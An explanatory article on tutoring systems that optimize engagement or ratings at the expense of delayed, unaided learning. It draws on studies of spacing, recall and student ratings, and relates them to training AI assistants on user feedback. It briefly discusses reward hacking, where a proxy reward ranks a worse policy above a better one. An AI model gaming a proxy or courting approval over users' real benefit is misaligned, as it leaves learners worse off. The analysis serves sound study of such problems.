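# When tutoring systems optimize engagement at the cost of long-term learning: the evidence and its lessons for training AI assistants

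## What a tutoring system optimizes, and what counts as learning

An intelligent tutoring system is software that gives a learner problems, estimates what the learner knows, and uses that estimate to adapt its feedback, hints and choice of the next problem. Researchers began building these systems in the late 1960s, and schools and colleges now use them for practice in subjects such as algebra, physics and biology. More recent tutors run on large language models and teach through open conversation.

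Developers of a tutoring system have to choose what to optimize. They can measure problems answered, minutes of use and good ratings within a day, but to measure what learners still know a month later, they have to wait and test them. The design that does best on the quick measures often does best on the later test too, but not always, so developers who rely on the quick measures can end up with a tutor that people use more and learn less from. Developers who train general AI assistants on users' ratings face a similar problem.

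### One session, step by step

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes a session as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per problem and the inner loop once per step, where a step is one action towards the solution, such as writing a line of algebra or drawing an arrow.

Suppose a student is using Andes, a tutor for college physics homework, to solve a problem about an elevator that is slowing as it travels down. The student draws the elevator's acceleration as an arrow pointing down. Andes colours the arrow red, because it is wrong, and the student clicks the hint button. The first hint only points out that the elevator is slowing. The second states the general rule that a slowing object accelerates in the direction opposite to its motion, the third applies the rule to this elevator, and the last tells the student to draw the arrow straight up. The student does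 so, the arrow turns green, and the next step begins.

Many tutors also update an estimate of the learner's knowledge after each answer. A common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, keeps a probability that the learner has mastered each skill. It uses four numbers: the starting probability, the chance of learning the skill at each attempt, the chance of guessing correctly without the skill, and the chance of slipping despite having it. In an invented example, these are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. A correct answer comes either from knowledge without a slip (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45) or from a lucky guess (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10), so the probability that the learner knew the skill is 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. Including the 0.1 chance that a learner who lacked the skill learned it from the attempt raises the estimate to 0.84. After a wrong answer, the same method gives 0.20.

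The outer loop then supplies the next problem. In some systems the student chooses from a menu or works through a fixed sequence. In others the software keeps assigning problems on a skill until the estimate passes a threshold, or looks for a problem that combines skills the student already has with one or two new ones.

Designers can tune nearly all of this, including the mastery threshold at which the tutor moves on. In the invented case, a second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.96 and a third to 0.99, so a tutor with a threshold of 0.95 stops after two problems and one with a threshold of 0.98 sets a third. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) examined this threshold using data from Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs over WhatsApp in seven African countries. Learners who finished a lesson at 0.98 or above got 83% of the next lesson's questions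 right, compared with 69% for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. After the statistical model accounted for differences between students and between problems, about 4 percentage points of that gap remained. Learners were not randomly assigned to thresholds, so even those 4 points may not be an effect of the extra practice.

Designers also set how hard the next problem is. When they make this choice, a desirable difficulty (a condition that lowers performance during practice but improves later results) can look like a fault. They choose whether feedback comes after every step or at the end, whether hints appear automatically or only on request, and how much the first hint reveals. Researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the choice of how much help to give, because both too little and too much reduce learning. Some students click straight through to the final hint, so designers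 may delay it or deduct points for requesting hints.

An algorithm can make these choices too. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a science tutor run by the non-profit CK-12 Foundation. After a wrong answer, the tutor shows one piece of help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or a few definitions, and the student tries again. The researchers first had the software pick help at random, then used the logs to find which help worked best for each question. The tutor's designers wanted students to gain knowledge and stay engaged, but the software couldn't observe either directly. The researchers instead scored the help by adding 0.4 times whether the second try was correct to 0.6 times an estimate of the student's ability, based on their first answers to questions across the whole session.

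### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | How much and how long people use a system | A pupil answers 25 problems in 40 minutes and logs in again on Thursday |
| Satisfaction signal | A user's immediate judgment of an interaction | A student taps the thumbs-up under an explanation |
| Practice performance | How well a learner does during practice, with whatever help the system gives | A learner driver parks neatly while the instructor says when to turn the wheel |
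| Retention | What a learner can still do after a delay of days or longer | A traveller orders dinner in Italian a month after the last lesson |
| Transfer | Success on problems that differ from those practised | A pupil who has drilled percentages on worksheets works out a discount in a shop |
| Unaided test | A test taken without the tutor, hints or AI | A written exam in a hall, with no phones |
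| Proxy | A quantity that someone measures and optimizes in place of the one that matters | A manager judges diligence by hours at the desk |
| Horizon | How far ahead the consequences counted by a measure or a reward reach | A teacher judges a lesson by the quiz at its end (an hour) or by the summer exam (months) |

One test can measure several of these things: an unaided test a month later, on unfamiliar problems, captures retention and transfer together.

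Engagement needs the most care because researchers measure it in different ways. In *From Heuristics to Analytics*, Qiu, Thomas and colleagues tracked 425 middle-school students on a mathematics tutor, measuring minutes practised and new skills mastered each week. The students averaged about 40 minutes and 25 problems a week. Minutes measure effort, but the count of mastered skills includes the software's estimate of learning, so a rise in each means something different. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) separates effort from learning by giving continued practice one score and accuracy on late, unaided first attempts another.

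### Effects in standard deviations

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers compare results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. They subtract the control group's average from the tutored group's and divide by the SD. If the tutored group averages 73, the control group averages 70 and the SD is 15, the effect is 0.2 SD. An effect of 0.25 SD moves the average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, according to the What Works Clearinghouse's rating scheme, a US standard for grading education studies.

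The psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb counts an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) as small and one of 0.8 SD as large. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) argued that such standards are too high for education and lead policymakers to dismiss useful programmes. According to the Center for Global Development's summary of his findings, the median effect in randomized education trials in high-income countries was 0.10 SD, and he proposed calling any effect above 0.20 SD large.

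An effect size in standard deviations (SD) also depends on which spread a study divides by. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and unrelated videos. Participants spent an hour on one of these between two unaided tests on questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did. The study divides by the SD of individual gains, about 16.4 points, which gives an effect of roughly 0.38 SD. Dividing by the SD of the scores themselves would give a different number. Participants took the second test straight after the session, so the result is not evidence about retention.

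### The problem stated formally

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that turns what the system has recorded so far into its next action: a problem, a hint, a message, or silence. After each of the $T$ actions in a session the system records a reward $r_t$, for instance 1 for every item the learner answers. Tuning or training searches for the policy with the largest expected total:

$$J_{\text{session}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

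The aim is a different quantity. Let $Y_d$ be the learner's score on an unaided test $d$ days later:

$$J_{\text{later}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_d \mid \pi\,\right]$$

The reward covers only the session, while the aim has a horizon of $d$ days. The two quantities can have different units because a developer only needs the session total to rank the policies correctly. If the total ranks the wrong policy first, learners lose the difference in $J_{\text{later}}$ between the best available policy and the one the developer picked.

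Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this idea of order an exact form. Two rewards are equivalent on a set of policies if they rank the whole set identically. They are hackable if the set contains some pair of policies that they rank in opposite ways:

$$J_{\text{session}}(\pi) < J_{\text{session}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{later}}(\pi) > J_{\text{later}}(\pi')$$

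Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom never scores a worse job above a better one, though it sometimes scores them equally. With a reward for the attic alone, a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms. They also proved that if every possible policy is allowed, including randomized ones, any two rewards are hackable unless they are equivalent or one of them is constant.

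That is a demanding standard. A developer comparing three versions of a tutor does not have to meet it, because the proxy only has to rank those three correctly. An algorithm that searches thousands of policies has many more chances to find a pair that the proxy ranks backwards.

In the CK-12 tutor, the best form of help can depend on whether it is judged by the student's next answer or by the whole session. On a biology question about membrane proteins, 77% of students answered correctly on their second try after seeing a paragraph from the lesson, against 69% after a hint explaining the prefix "mono-". But the hint led to a higher ability estimate for the whole session, 0.20 against 0.09. The margins of error on these estimates overlap, so the reversal on this question could be due to chance. Schmucker and colleagues also found the trade-off when they compared policies across 178 questions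 where the choice of help made a detectable difference to the ability estimate. Choosing help to maximize correct second tries gave 67% correct and an ability estimate of 0.25, while choosing it to maximize the ability estimate gave 61% and 0.33. Both measures come from inside the tutor, so neither is a substitute for $Y_d$.

### Items times gain

Learning can be written as the number of items practised, $n$, times the average gain per item, $g$, in points on a later unaided test. This largely explains when engagement works as a proxy for learning. The figures below are invented.

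| Version | Items practised | Gain per item | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| B | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| C | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |

A developer who counts items ranks the versions C, A, B, but the order by learning is C, B, A. If all three are available, the developer correctly chooses C. If only A and B are available, the developer chooses A, and each learner gains 3 fewer points than with B. Looking only at the gain per item can also lead to the wrong choice. B has the highest gain per item and C the lowest, so a developer using that measure would choose B from the three, and each learner would gain 2 fewer points than with C.

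More items mean more learning whenever $n$ grows by a larger factor than $g$ shrinks. Going from B to A multiplies the items by 1.5 but divides the gain by 1.8, so learning falls. Going from B to C multiplies the items by 2.5 and divides the gain by 2.25, so learning rises.

Measuring learning over a whole term can again change which version does better. Suppose version A keeps its users for ten sessions and version B, which is harder, keeps them for eight. Over the term, A's users gain 150 points and B's gain 144. The best reason to care about return visits is that people learn nothing more from a tutor they have stopped using.

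The decomposition has a basis in how researchers model practice. In the Additive Factors Model, which Qiu and colleagues use, each earlier opportunity to practise a skill raises the log-odds of a correct answer by a fixed learning rate. Real gains per item usually shrink with practice, so multiplying by a constant $g$ overstates what the fiftieth item adds.

### When more use means more learning

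A rise in engagement can therefore be good or bad, depending on what caused it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about online platforms, using a model of users who are partly impulsive and partly far-sighted. It compares the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl. Refilling the bowl is kind if it held salad, but perhaps not if it held potato chips, which guests may eat more of than they would like. Shorter waits for a tutor's replies could lead students to do more items without making any item less useful. Easier items could increase the number just as much, but at the expense of $g$.

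StudentBench linked engagement to learning in mathematics. Across 1,137 sessions, students whose tutor replied faster tended to write to it more often. Those who wrote more often tended to get more practice problems right, and those who got more right tended to improve more between the two tests. These links were not statistically significant in the verbal sessions. Students there sent fewer but longer messages, so message count may have been a poor measure of their engagement.

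Correlations like these do not establish the value of $g$. In a trial of an AI science tutor for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16, each extra question answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. But *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) warns that pupils decided for themselves how many questions to answer, and motivated pupils may both answer more and score higher anyway. Even if 0.18 were the true average of $g$ for this tutor, $g$ could be different in a redesigned one.

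A change can raise engagement and lower the outcome even when users who engage more tend to have better outcomes. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes this surrogate paradox for streaming services, where people with more free time both watch more and stay subscribed longer. A change that adds many hours among loyal viewers but drives away a few who were already close to leaving raises average viewing and loses subscribers. A tutor could do the same by adding practice for pupils who have already mastered the material while driving away some who have not.

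It is hard to say how often this happens in tutoring. The nearest large body of evidence is in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run, and suspected that published work overstates the problem because reversals make better stories. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The exceptions are concentrated in certain areas, including content quality. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. But these studies mostly compare short-term use or revenue with later use or revenue. A tutoring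 system aims to raise test scores, which are a different kind of quantity, so the 95% figure is not an estimate of how often item counts and learning agree.

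## Measuring learning after a delay and without help

Practice performance is easy for a tutor to record but a poor guide to what learners retain. In several experiments, the practice method that produced more correct answers during the session led to fewer correct answers weeks later.

### Learning and performance

Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, define performance as what a teacher can observe during instruction, and learning as the more or less permanent change in knowledge that the teacher wants to produce. Researchers can't observe learning directly, so they infer it from later tests. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, measure it by long-term retention or transfer.

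Learning and performance can change independently. In some early experiments, animals wandered around a maze, apparently aimlessly, and showed how much they had learned only after the researchers added a reward. Developers of tutors have more reason to worry about the opposite case, in which students improve steadily during a session but retain almost nothing.

Bjork and Bjork explain this with two quantities. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can bring something to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly it is tied to other things the person knows. A hotel room number has high retrieval strength during the stay but little storage strength, so most guests forget it within weeks. A childhood phone number may be hard to recall but quick to relearn. Performance at any moment depends only on retrieval strength, but storage strength slows later forgetting and speeds up relearning.

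On this account, practice adds little or no storage strength while the material is fresh, and more once retrieval strength has dropped. A student who solves a percentage problem thirty seconds after watching someone solve a similar one will probably get it right and gain little. A week later, the same student has to reconstruct the method, makes more mistakes, and gains more from each success. Bjork and Bjork's main examples of desirable difficulties are spacing out practice, mixing problem types, varying the conditions of practice, and asking learners to recall material instead of showing it to them again.

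### Recalling a text or reading it again

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, asked 120 undergraduates to read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. The students then reread one passage for seven minutes and spent seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember of the other, without feedback. The researchers divided each passage into 30 ideas and counted how many the students could recall later.

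Students tested after five minutes recalled 81% of a passage they had reread and 75% of one they had practised recalling. Those tested after two days remembered less of the reread passage (54%) than of the one they had practised recalling (68%), and after a week the figures were 42% and 56%. Extra exposure can't explain the benefit of recall, because rereading showed students the whole passage again, while recall took them back only to the 70% or so that they could remember.

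In a second experiment, 180 students worked on one passage for four periods. Some read it in all four, some read it in the first three and recalled it in the last, and some read it in the first and recalled it in the other three. The table gives the share of the passage's ideas they remembered on the final test.

| Final test | Read four times | Read three times, recalled once | Read once, recalled three times |
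|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| After 1 week | 40% | 56% | 61% |

Students who only read the passage read it 14.2 times on average, while those who recalled it three times read it 3.4 times. A developer who counted readings, or who tested students at the end of the session, would have ranked the least effective method first. The second experiment gave the recall group more time, because recall periods lasted ten minutes and reading periods five, but the first experiment gave both methods equal time and found the same reversal.

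### Spreading practice out

Rohrer and Taylor (2006), in *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practise*, found a similar pattern in mathematics, but it took longer to appear. They taught 116 undergraduates to calculate how many different orderings a sequence such as abbbcc has (60 in this case). One group solved ten problems in a single session, while the other solved five and then five more a week later. Everyone saw the solution after each attempt, and no problem appeared twice.

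On the last five practice problems, the group that did everything in one session scored 94% and the spaced group 85%, presumably because the spaced group had forgotten some of the method during the week. On a test one week after the last problem, the one-session group scored 75% and the spaced group 70%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among students tested after four weeks instead, the one-session group scored 32% and the spaced group 64%. With only the one-week test, Rohrer and Taylor would have concluded that the schedule made no difference.

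Another 100 students were asked to solve either three or nine problems in one session. Tripling the practice made no detectable difference. The two groups scored 67% and 69% after one week, and 27% and 28% after four. This fits the storage-strength account, since most students had the method fresh in mind after three problems with solutions. But each group had fewer than 30 students at each delay, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

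### A stricter mastery threshold

A tutor's mastery threshold determines how much of this extra practice students do. The Rori study did not assign thresholds at random, but Matayoshi, Cosyn and two colleagues did in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*. They ran their experiment in ALEKS, which teaches mainly mathematics and chemistry to more than 7 million users. All four work for the company that makes ALEKS.

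A student starts each ALEKS topic with a score of 0. A correct answer adds 1 point, or 2 if the previous answer was also correct, and a wrong answer usually takes 1 away. So two correct answers in a row give a score of 3, and three in a row give 5. Five wrong answers in a row count as a failed attempt, and the system suggests another topic. Between April 2023 and November 2024, whenever a student began a topic, the software had a 5% chance of requiring a score of 3 and a 5% chance of requiring 5. Otherwise, it used the topic's usual rule. The experiment covered almost 33 million attempts at topics.

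| | Score of 3 required | Score of 5 required |
|---|---|---|
| Topics mastered | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| Topics failed | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Topics left incomplete | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Average time per topic | 5.1 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

Students held to the stricter threshold, a score of 5, took 29% more time and mastered slightly fewer topics. To measure retention, Matayoshi and colleagues used the regular assessments in ALEKS, which each include one randomly chosen question that does not affect the result. In the first week after mastering a topic, students who had needed a score of 5 were just under 3 percentage points more likely to answer such a question correctly. After six weeks, when students answered about 60% of these questions correctly, the advantage was between 1 and 2 points. Some of this small advantage may come from selection, because weaker students are less likely to reach a score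 of 5 and those who don't are left out of the comparison.

As a rough calculation, suppose students start 100 topics and later retain 60% of those they master at a score of 3, or 61.5% of those they master at a score of 5. Either way they retain between 48 and 49 topics, but the stricter threshold takes them 11 hours and the looser one 8.5. This slightly understates retention under the stricter threshold because it leaves out students who reached 3 or 4 points and stopped; including them would add about one topic. With the 2.5 hours they saved, students on the looser threshold could start another 29 topics and retain about 14.

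The stricter threshold's advantage was larger than average when a student's first answer on a topic was wrong. It began at more than 4 points in these cases, though it also shrank with time. Topics that students tended to forget benefited more too. Matayoshi and colleagues suggest reserving the stricter threshold for topics like these.

The ALEKS result is compatible with the spacing experiment, because a stricter threshold adds questions of the same kind, mostly in the same sitting, when retrieval strength is already high. This makes practice longer without adding a desirable difficulty.

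### Mixing problem types

A student who faces ten similar problems in a row can reuse one method without working out why it applies. Interleaving orders problems so that neighbouring ones need different methods, which forces the student to choose a method for each problem.

Doug Rohrer and colleagues tested this in 54 seventh-grade mathematics classes in Florida, with 787 students. They randomly assigned classes to worksheets with the problem types mostly mixed or mostly grouped. According to the What Works Clearinghouse's review of *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), both groups solved the same problems, on eight worksheets over 103 days, and then did the same mixed review sheet. A month after the review sheet, they took an unannounced test. The US Institute of Education Sciences, which funded the trial, reports in *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved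 Mathematics Practice* that students with mixed worksheets scored 61% and those with grouped worksheets 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations.

That is a very large effect for a trial in ordinary classrooms. The Clearinghouse gave the trial its top rating for design, though the researchers had written the test themselves. Mixing the problems also spread each type over more worksheets, so some of the benefit probably came from spacing.

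A larger replication has so far found a much smaller effect. In *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Matlen reports preliminary results for 813 students in 51 classes across eight US school districts, who practised for a full year on an online platform, ASSISTments. On a test four weeks after the last practice, the mixed group scored 0.18 SD higher, a difference just short of statistical significance. One more cohort is still to come. An effect of this size would still be above the median of 0.10 SD that Kraft found for education trials, but it is less than a quarter of the effect in Florida. Matlen's study differs from the original in its schools, length and use of computers, and the results so far can't show which of these differences, if any, explains the smaller effect.

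### How long to wait

A developer drawing on these experiments has to decide when to give the test, which problems to use, and what help to remove. Each choice can hide a real effect or create a misleading one.

Testing after a short delay hid the benefit of recall in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments and the benefit of spacing in Rohrer and Taylor's. It can also make a method whose effect fades look better than it is. Rohrer and Taylor describe an earlier review of 51 comparisons in which extra practice after mastery raised scores by 0.75 SD on average. Only seven of those comparisons used a delay of more than a week, and the largest effects came from tests within an hour. In one biology experiment that included a longer delay, students who had studied three times as much scored twice as high after two days, but only 7% higher after 19 days.

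The right delay before testing depends on when learners will need the material. If they need it for an exam on Friday, then Friday is the right day to test them, and cramming may well produce the best scores. Even four weeks may be too short a delay when a course next term builds on this term's algebra.

Developers also have to measure the delay from each learner's last practice. Rohrer and Taylor criticize an experiment in which one group practised only on day 1, another spaced its practice out until day 22, and both took the test on day 36. The first group had 35 days to forget and the second had only 14, which would have favoured the second group even if spacing itself had no effect.

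Testing the same learners at several delays can distort the later scores, because each test is also a chance to practise recall. Roediger and Karpicke avoided this by testing a separate group of students at each delay: five minutes, two days and a week. A developer can do the same by randomly choosing which learners get the early test.

### The same problems or new ones

If the test repeats the practice problems, learners can do well by remembering the answers. Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues (2026) reviewed school experiments on practice tests in *Testing frequency and student achievement*. Among the experiments that compared separate groups of pupils, effects were about 0.2 SD larger when the final test was identical to the practice test, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Repeating the questions is reasonable if learners need to remember those facts, such as the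 meanings of words. A developer who wants to know whether learners can use a method needs to test them on new problems.

The order of the problems matters too. Bjork and Bjork describe an experiment in which people learned three sequences of arm movements, each of which knocked down a set of small barriers. Everyone practised each sequence 18 times, either one sequence at a time or in random order. The people who practised one sequence at a time improved faster. But when the researchers tested both groups in random order ten days later, the one-at-a-time group seemed to have learned almost nothing, while the random-practice group did far better. When the test took one sequence at a time, the two groups did about equally well.

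A mathematics test that groups its problems by type could hide the benefit of interleaving in the same way. Students can infer the method from the grouping, so they don't have to choose it themselves, which is the skill that mixed practice trains. But testing only with mixed problems may favour the version of the tutor that used them for practice. It is better to arrange the test problems as learners will meet them outside the tutor, which for most exams means mixing them.

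Varied practice can show a benefit even when the test matches the conditions of unvaried practice. Bjork and Bjork also describe children who practised throwing beanbags at a target they couldn't see as they threw. One group always threw from the same distance, and the other threw from nearer and farther away. On a later test at the first group's distance, the second group did better, even though they had never practised there.

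### Which help to remove

Help left in the test tends to shrink differences in what learners know. Suppose a learner can solve a share $k$ of the problems alone, and that help leads to a correct answer on a share $h$ of the rest. The learner's score is then

$$s = k + (1-k)h$$

If help works equally well for users of two versions of a tutor, A and B, the gap between their scores is

$$s_A - s_B = (1-h)(k_A - k_B)$$

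Suppose A's users can solve 60% of the problems alone and B's users 40%. If hints help each group solve half of the problems they would otherwise miss, the groups score 80% and 70%, which halves the gap. If the last hint gives the answer, the gap can disappear entirely.

Help can also reverse the ranking of A and B. If B's users use hints well enough that $h$ is 0.8 for them, they score 88% and beat A's users, who know more. An unaided test therefore has to remove hints, worked examples and subtler help, such as wrong steps marked in colour or a lesson title that gives away the method. A formula sheet can stay if learners will always have one.

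Researchers also need to check whether students had help during practice. In Murray, Horner and Göbel's *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice*, about half the results from spaced practice within mathematics courses came from settings where students could have looked back at their earlier work. Some students may have copied a method that the researchers wanted them to remember.

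### When difficulty does not help

Bjork and Bjork stress that many difficulties are bad for learning. A difficulty is desirable only if learners have the knowledge and skills to respond to it successfully. The students in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments gained from recall without any feedback, but they could already remember about 70% of the passage on their first try. A beginner who can't recall any of the material has no memory of it for recall practice to strengthen.

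Spacing carries a similar risk, because a student who has forgotten the method by the second session may waste that session if they don't see a solution. Emeny, Hartwig and Rohrer (2021), in *Spaced mathematics practice improves test scores and reduces overconfidence*, removed this risk by showing 11- and 12-year-olds the solution after every problem and having them correct their work. The pupils solved 12 problems, either in one session or in three sessions a week apart, and took a test on new problems four weeks later. Spacing raised scores by 0.61 SD in the first experiment (44 pupils) and 0.39 SD in the second (55 pupils). These figures are in units of the SD of the differences between each pupil's two scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.83 from Florida.

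Emeny and colleagues discuss a laboratory experiment that found no significant benefit from spacing, although it used the same kind of permutation problem as Rohrer and Taylor. After five weeks, students scored about 25% if they had practised in one session, 30% if they had left a one-day gap, and nearly 40% if they had left 11 days. Because scores rose with the gap, the experiment is only weak evidence that spacing fails. Students had seen solutions to only half of the practice problems, and Emeny and colleagues suggest that this sparse feedback and the short gaps may have weakened the effect. They call the feedback explanation conjecture because no study of spacing in mathematics had varied feedback.

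Recent reviews support spacing more firmly than recall practice, at least in mathematics. Murray and colleagues combined 27 studies and found that spacing raised mathematics scores by 0.28 SD. The effect was 0.43 SD when students learned a single procedure in isolation and 0.24 SD when the practice was part of a course, though the difference could be due to chance. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) covered classrooms more generally and found a moderate benefit across 31 results.

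Murray and colleagues found only seven studies comparing recall with restudy in mathematics. The average benefit of recall was 0.18 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.44, so there may be no benefit. Earlier reviews across other subjects had estimated the benefit at 0.5 SD or more. The effect may be smaller in mathematics partly because restudying there often means following a worked example, which is a better way to learn than rereading a passage. In the separate-group experiments that Dietrichson and colleagues reviewed, practice tests beat restudy by 0.22 SD but beat worked examples by only 0.06 SD, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

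Dietrichson and colleagues also found signs that practice tests help less with complex material. One explanation is that complex material requires learners to hold several connected ideas in mind at once, and the connections are easier to see in a worked example than in a test. This limit may not apply to spacing. In a doctoral thesis on mathematics learning, Murray (2026) found no evidence that a task's complexity changed the benefit of spacing it out.

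In the school experiments on practice tests that compared separate groups, the final test came on average less than a week after the last practice test. Like the short-delay studies of extra practice, these experiments are therefore poor evidence about what pupils remember months later. Where the comparison group took no practice tests, the average effect was 0.22 SD, but results varied so widely that Dietrichson and colleagues estimate the effect in a new setting could fall anywhere between −0.49 and 0.92 SD. A developer who adds recall questions to a tutor has reason to expect a benefit, but needs a delayed test to find out whether that tutor's learners get one.

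## Checking whether learners' ratings track what they learn

In some experiments, learners gave higher ratings to the teaching that taught them less. Learners can rate a lesson with one tap, but their ratings can stand in for a delayed test only if they can tell how much they are learning and rate lessons accordingly.

### Feeling of learning in a physics class

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics to 149 Harvard students. Late in an introductory course, the researchers randomly split the students between two rooms for two classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, students in one room tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor explained each solution. Students in the other room listened to an experienced lecturer solve the same problems. For the next class, on fluids,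 the groups swapped methods. The slides, handouts and solutions were the same in both rooms.

At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question test. The person who wrote the tests had not seen the teaching materials, and the instructors had not seen the tests. After active classes, students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test than after lectures but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. They were also more eager to have all their physics classes taught as lectures than as active classes. The experiment can't show how much of the active group's advantage lasted, because students took the test straight after class.

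Deslauriers and colleagues think students judged their learning by how smoothly the class went. A clear lecture gives students few chances to notice what they don't understand. Students who attempt a problem first keep running into gaps in their knowledge and take the effort as a sign that they are learning badly. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 called the active classes disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and none complained about working in groups.

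The survey responses fit this explanation. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and they mostly took "effective" to mean clear and well organized. Once the researchers accounted for that rating, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. This is fairly weak evidence about causes, since each student gave both ratings on the same form.

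Deslauriers and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who saw the poor speaker expected to remember less, but both groups recalled the same amount. Learners can also misjudge how much they learn from different practice schedules. In the spacing experiments by Emeny and colleagues, pupils were less overconfident after spaced practice than after a single session.

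Beginners may be the worst judges of how much they have learned. In the Harvard experiment, students' feeling of learning tracked their test scores more closely among those who already knew more physics. This is a problem for tutoring systems, whose users are mostly beginners in the subject they are studying.

Active teaching does not always lower ratings. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomized crossover trial in which students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students had finished a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to analyse either data from an experiment they had taken part in or a ready-made dataset.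 The active groups showed more knowledge and confidence but were no more satisfied, though only 39 students completed the questionnaire. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, an observational survey, found a pattern closer to the Harvard result. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little.

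Teachers may be able to correct the misjudgment. At the start of another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining why active learning works and why it can feel unproductive. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning's effectiveness had improved. Deslauriers and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of those students might have changed their minds without the explanation.

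### Ratings of professors and grades in later courses

Universities have compared ratings with learning over much longer periods than a single class. The comparison is hard to interpret when students choose their professors, because strong students may pick the popular ones. Professors who mark their own students' exams can also raise grades without teaching more.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoided both problems by using records from the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses, so each calculus professor gets a similar mix of students. All calculus students follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams. One professor marks question 1 for every student, another marks question 2, and so on. Students must then take further courses that build on calculus, including aeronautics and electrical engineering, even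 if they disliked calculus or did badly in it.

Carrell and West could therefore estimate each professor's effect on students' calculus grades and on the same students' grades in the later courses. They ranked the professors on each effect and on students' ratings of how effectively the professor had helped them learn. The ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the effect on calculus grades and −0.31 with the effect on later grades. The professor with the worst effect on later grades had the sixth-best ratings.

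Asking students directly about learning made no difference. Professors whom students rated higher on the "amount you learned in the course" tended to have better effects on calculus grades and worse effects on later grades. Developers who replace "Did you like this lesson?" with "Did you learn from this lesson?" may not get a better proxy for learning.

Carrell and West suggest several explanations. Professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it, while the more experienced ones covered the ideas more broadly. Students with a disappointing calculus grade may also have worked harder afterwards, in which case some of the later advantage would come from that effort rather than from the professor's teaching.

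The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A professor who was 1 SD better than average raised grades by only about 0.05 SD, whether in calculus or in later courses. In an earlier version of the study, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West described ratings only as poor predictors of later achievement. The records therefore give good reason to doubt that ratings identify the professors whose students do well later, but less reason to think that highly rated professors do harm.

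Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan. They followed students who entered in 1998, when the university randomly assigned students to a class for each compulsory course. All classes in a course covered the same material, and students in the same degree programme sat the same exam. They measured each teacher's effectiveness by students' grades in other compulsory courses, mostly later ones. On this measure, students of the best and worst teachers differed by an average of 0.23 SD.

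More effective teachers got worse ratings. Teachers whose students got high grades in their course got better ratings, but teachers at Bocconi marked their own classes' papers, so some of those grades may reflect lenient marking. Braga and colleagues explain the ratings with a model in which good teachers demand more effort and students rate how pleasant the course was overall. Weaker students find that effort more unpleasant, so they are more likely to give a good teacher a low rating.

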